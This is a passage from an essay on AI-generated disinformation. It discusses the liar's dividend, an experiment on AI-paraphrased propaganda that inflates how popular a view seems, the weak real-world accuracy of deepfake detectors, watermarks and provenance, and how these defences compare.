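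This doubt can also hurt honest people. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a "proof of life" video as AI made people unsure what was real, according to a New York Times report cited in the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*.

Defenders of deception-centred threat models can cite the liar's dividend as a good argument for provenance, because a reliable record of where footage came from would help show that it is genuine when someone falsely denies it. Critics of those models can also cite it, because a public that has heard constantly about undetectable fakes is more likely to accept "it's a deepfake" as an excuse.

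### A majority that does not exist

With the mass-produced posts known as AIPasta, intimidation could depend on deception. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took posts that many accounts had copied word for word in two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that a powerful elite had used COVID-19 for profit. They had a ChatGPT model reword the posts, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied but barely changed the meaning. They then showed 1,200 participants the identical copies, the reworded posts or unrelated material.

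Neither identical copies nor reworded posts (AIPasta) significantly increased belief in the campaigns' claims across the whole sample. The reworded posts did raise participants' estimates of how widely other people accepted the false story, by 1.7 points on the study's measure (plausible range 0.2 to 3.2). The identical copies raised those estimates by 1.2 points, but that increase and the difference between the two effects could both be due to chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that AIPasta can make a view seem more popular, but not that it does so better than identical copies. The increase was larger among Republicans and among people less familiar with the topics.

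An apparent majority matters because people are less likely to protest if they expect few others to join. Propaganda strengthened that expectation in the 2018 experiment in China, and AIPasta could create the same impression without a state broadcaster.

This form of intimidation works only if readers are wrong about how many people wrote the posts, though they needn't be wrong about anything the posts say. Unlike a compulsory broadcast, hundreds of posts that visibly come from one language model don't demonstrate power, because anyone with a computer can produce them. Defences against deception therefore also protect against this kind of fear, as they would with the invented crowds cheering for Ibrahim Traoré.

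The experiment measured how popular a view seemed, not whether anyone became less willing to speak. A small shift in perceived popularity would silence only people already close to giving up, although months of such posts might have a larger effect than a few minutes in a survey. Experts in *The Verification Crisis* (2026) rated video as the greatest threat, but several were more troubled by text, because it allows "synthetic consensus" on an industrial scale. Daepp and colleagues similarly conclude that the main risk from AI propaganda is its efficiency, including lower detectability, rather than its photorealism.

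Dash and colleagues found that leading AI-text detectors performed poorly at recognising the reworded posts as AI-generated. Investigators may learn more from the accounts than from the wording. Canadian officials relied partly on the accounts when they traced a campaign to Spamouflage.

### Detectors and provenance on real material

Image and video detectors also struggle outside the laboratory. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 50%. The best detectors from universities and government reached about 75% for images and 74% for videos. Paid tools generally did better but also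 had trouble with real political deepfakes.

One reason is that most detectors learn from clean laboratory examples, while platforms compress what people upload. About 87% of the images in the test were only 480p or 720p. Developers also often train detectors on single faces, whereas many political fakes show crowds, burning flags or cartoon versions of politicians.

This performance is too weak for automatic labels, as an invented example shows. Suppose 59 of every 1,000 images in a feed are fake, and a detector catches 70% of the fakes and wrongly flags 30% of the genuine images, roughly what an AUC in the mid-70s allows. It would flag 41 fakes and 282 genuine images, so about seven of every eight warnings would be wrong. Those false warnings would add to the doubt that liars exploit.

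Detectors can be more useful for measuring how far deepfakes spread. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It flagged 5.9% of the election-related images, many of them harmless. Harmful deepfakes drew only 0.1% of all views on X.

This helps to answer the objection that lists of incidents miss the best fakes, because the software did not need a viewer or journalist to notice anything. The software could still miss fakes from unfamiliar generators. It could also count too many. If it wrongly flagged 2% of genuine images, those would make up about a third of all the images it flagged. But errors would have to be very large, and concentrated in popular posts, for the true share of views to be major rather than about 0.1%.

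Watermarks and provenance records avoid guesswork because software looks for a mark that the generating tool added. Google's Veo 3 embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID, so the right software could in principle identify clips that most viewers in the *Synthetic Realities* experiment took for real. This method works only for media made with tools that add marks.

Google's tool gave contradictory results for the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, so even a major company's tool may not settle a dispute. Lin and colleagues also warn that users may trust anything without a mark. A system meant to expose AI would then make ordinary edits and false captions more believable.

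### What the defences change once people know

All of these defences were designed mainly to tell people something they do not know. The table compares what each does against fakes that viewers do not recognise and fakes that they already recognise.

| Defence | When people do not know | When people already know |
|---|---|---|
| General warnings and media literacy tips | Mixed results, and they can lower trust in real footage | Nothing left to reveal |
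| Specific warning or fact-check | Lowers belief and removes part of the harm | Confirms what viewers know; reputations may still suffer |
| "AI-generated" label on an argument | No measurable loss of persuasion | None |
| Detection software | Can expose a fake, with frequent errors on political material | Confirms the obvious, but could help a platform find copies |
| Watermark or provenance record | Identifies marked files and can support genuine ones | May show which tool made the file |

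These experiments measured whether people believed a claim, thought someone guilty or liked a politician. They did not measure fear, so they cannot show whether a label would have made the "Chipocalypse Now" post less frightening to someone in Chicago. It probably would not have, because a warning works by making people doubt that a video shows a real event, and the person who made the post would still command the troops.

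Labels might help more when the target's fear depends on other people's beliefs, as Lau's partly did. But the results from Carter, Pelosi and Buma suggest that a notice to her neighbours would not have fully protected her reputation, because some people think less of a person after watching a fake they do not believe. Removing the images, as intimate-image laws require, does not rely on viewers' judgement in the same way.

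Caitlin Roper did not need a label to know the pictures of her death were fake, but it might have helped her to know who made them. Provenance marks could help police find the sender of a threatening image. A mark like the one that tied Trump's picture of a White House column to OpenAI's software could lead them to the company whose tool made the image, and the company might have a record of the account. A careful sender could avoid this by using a model that leaves no mark.
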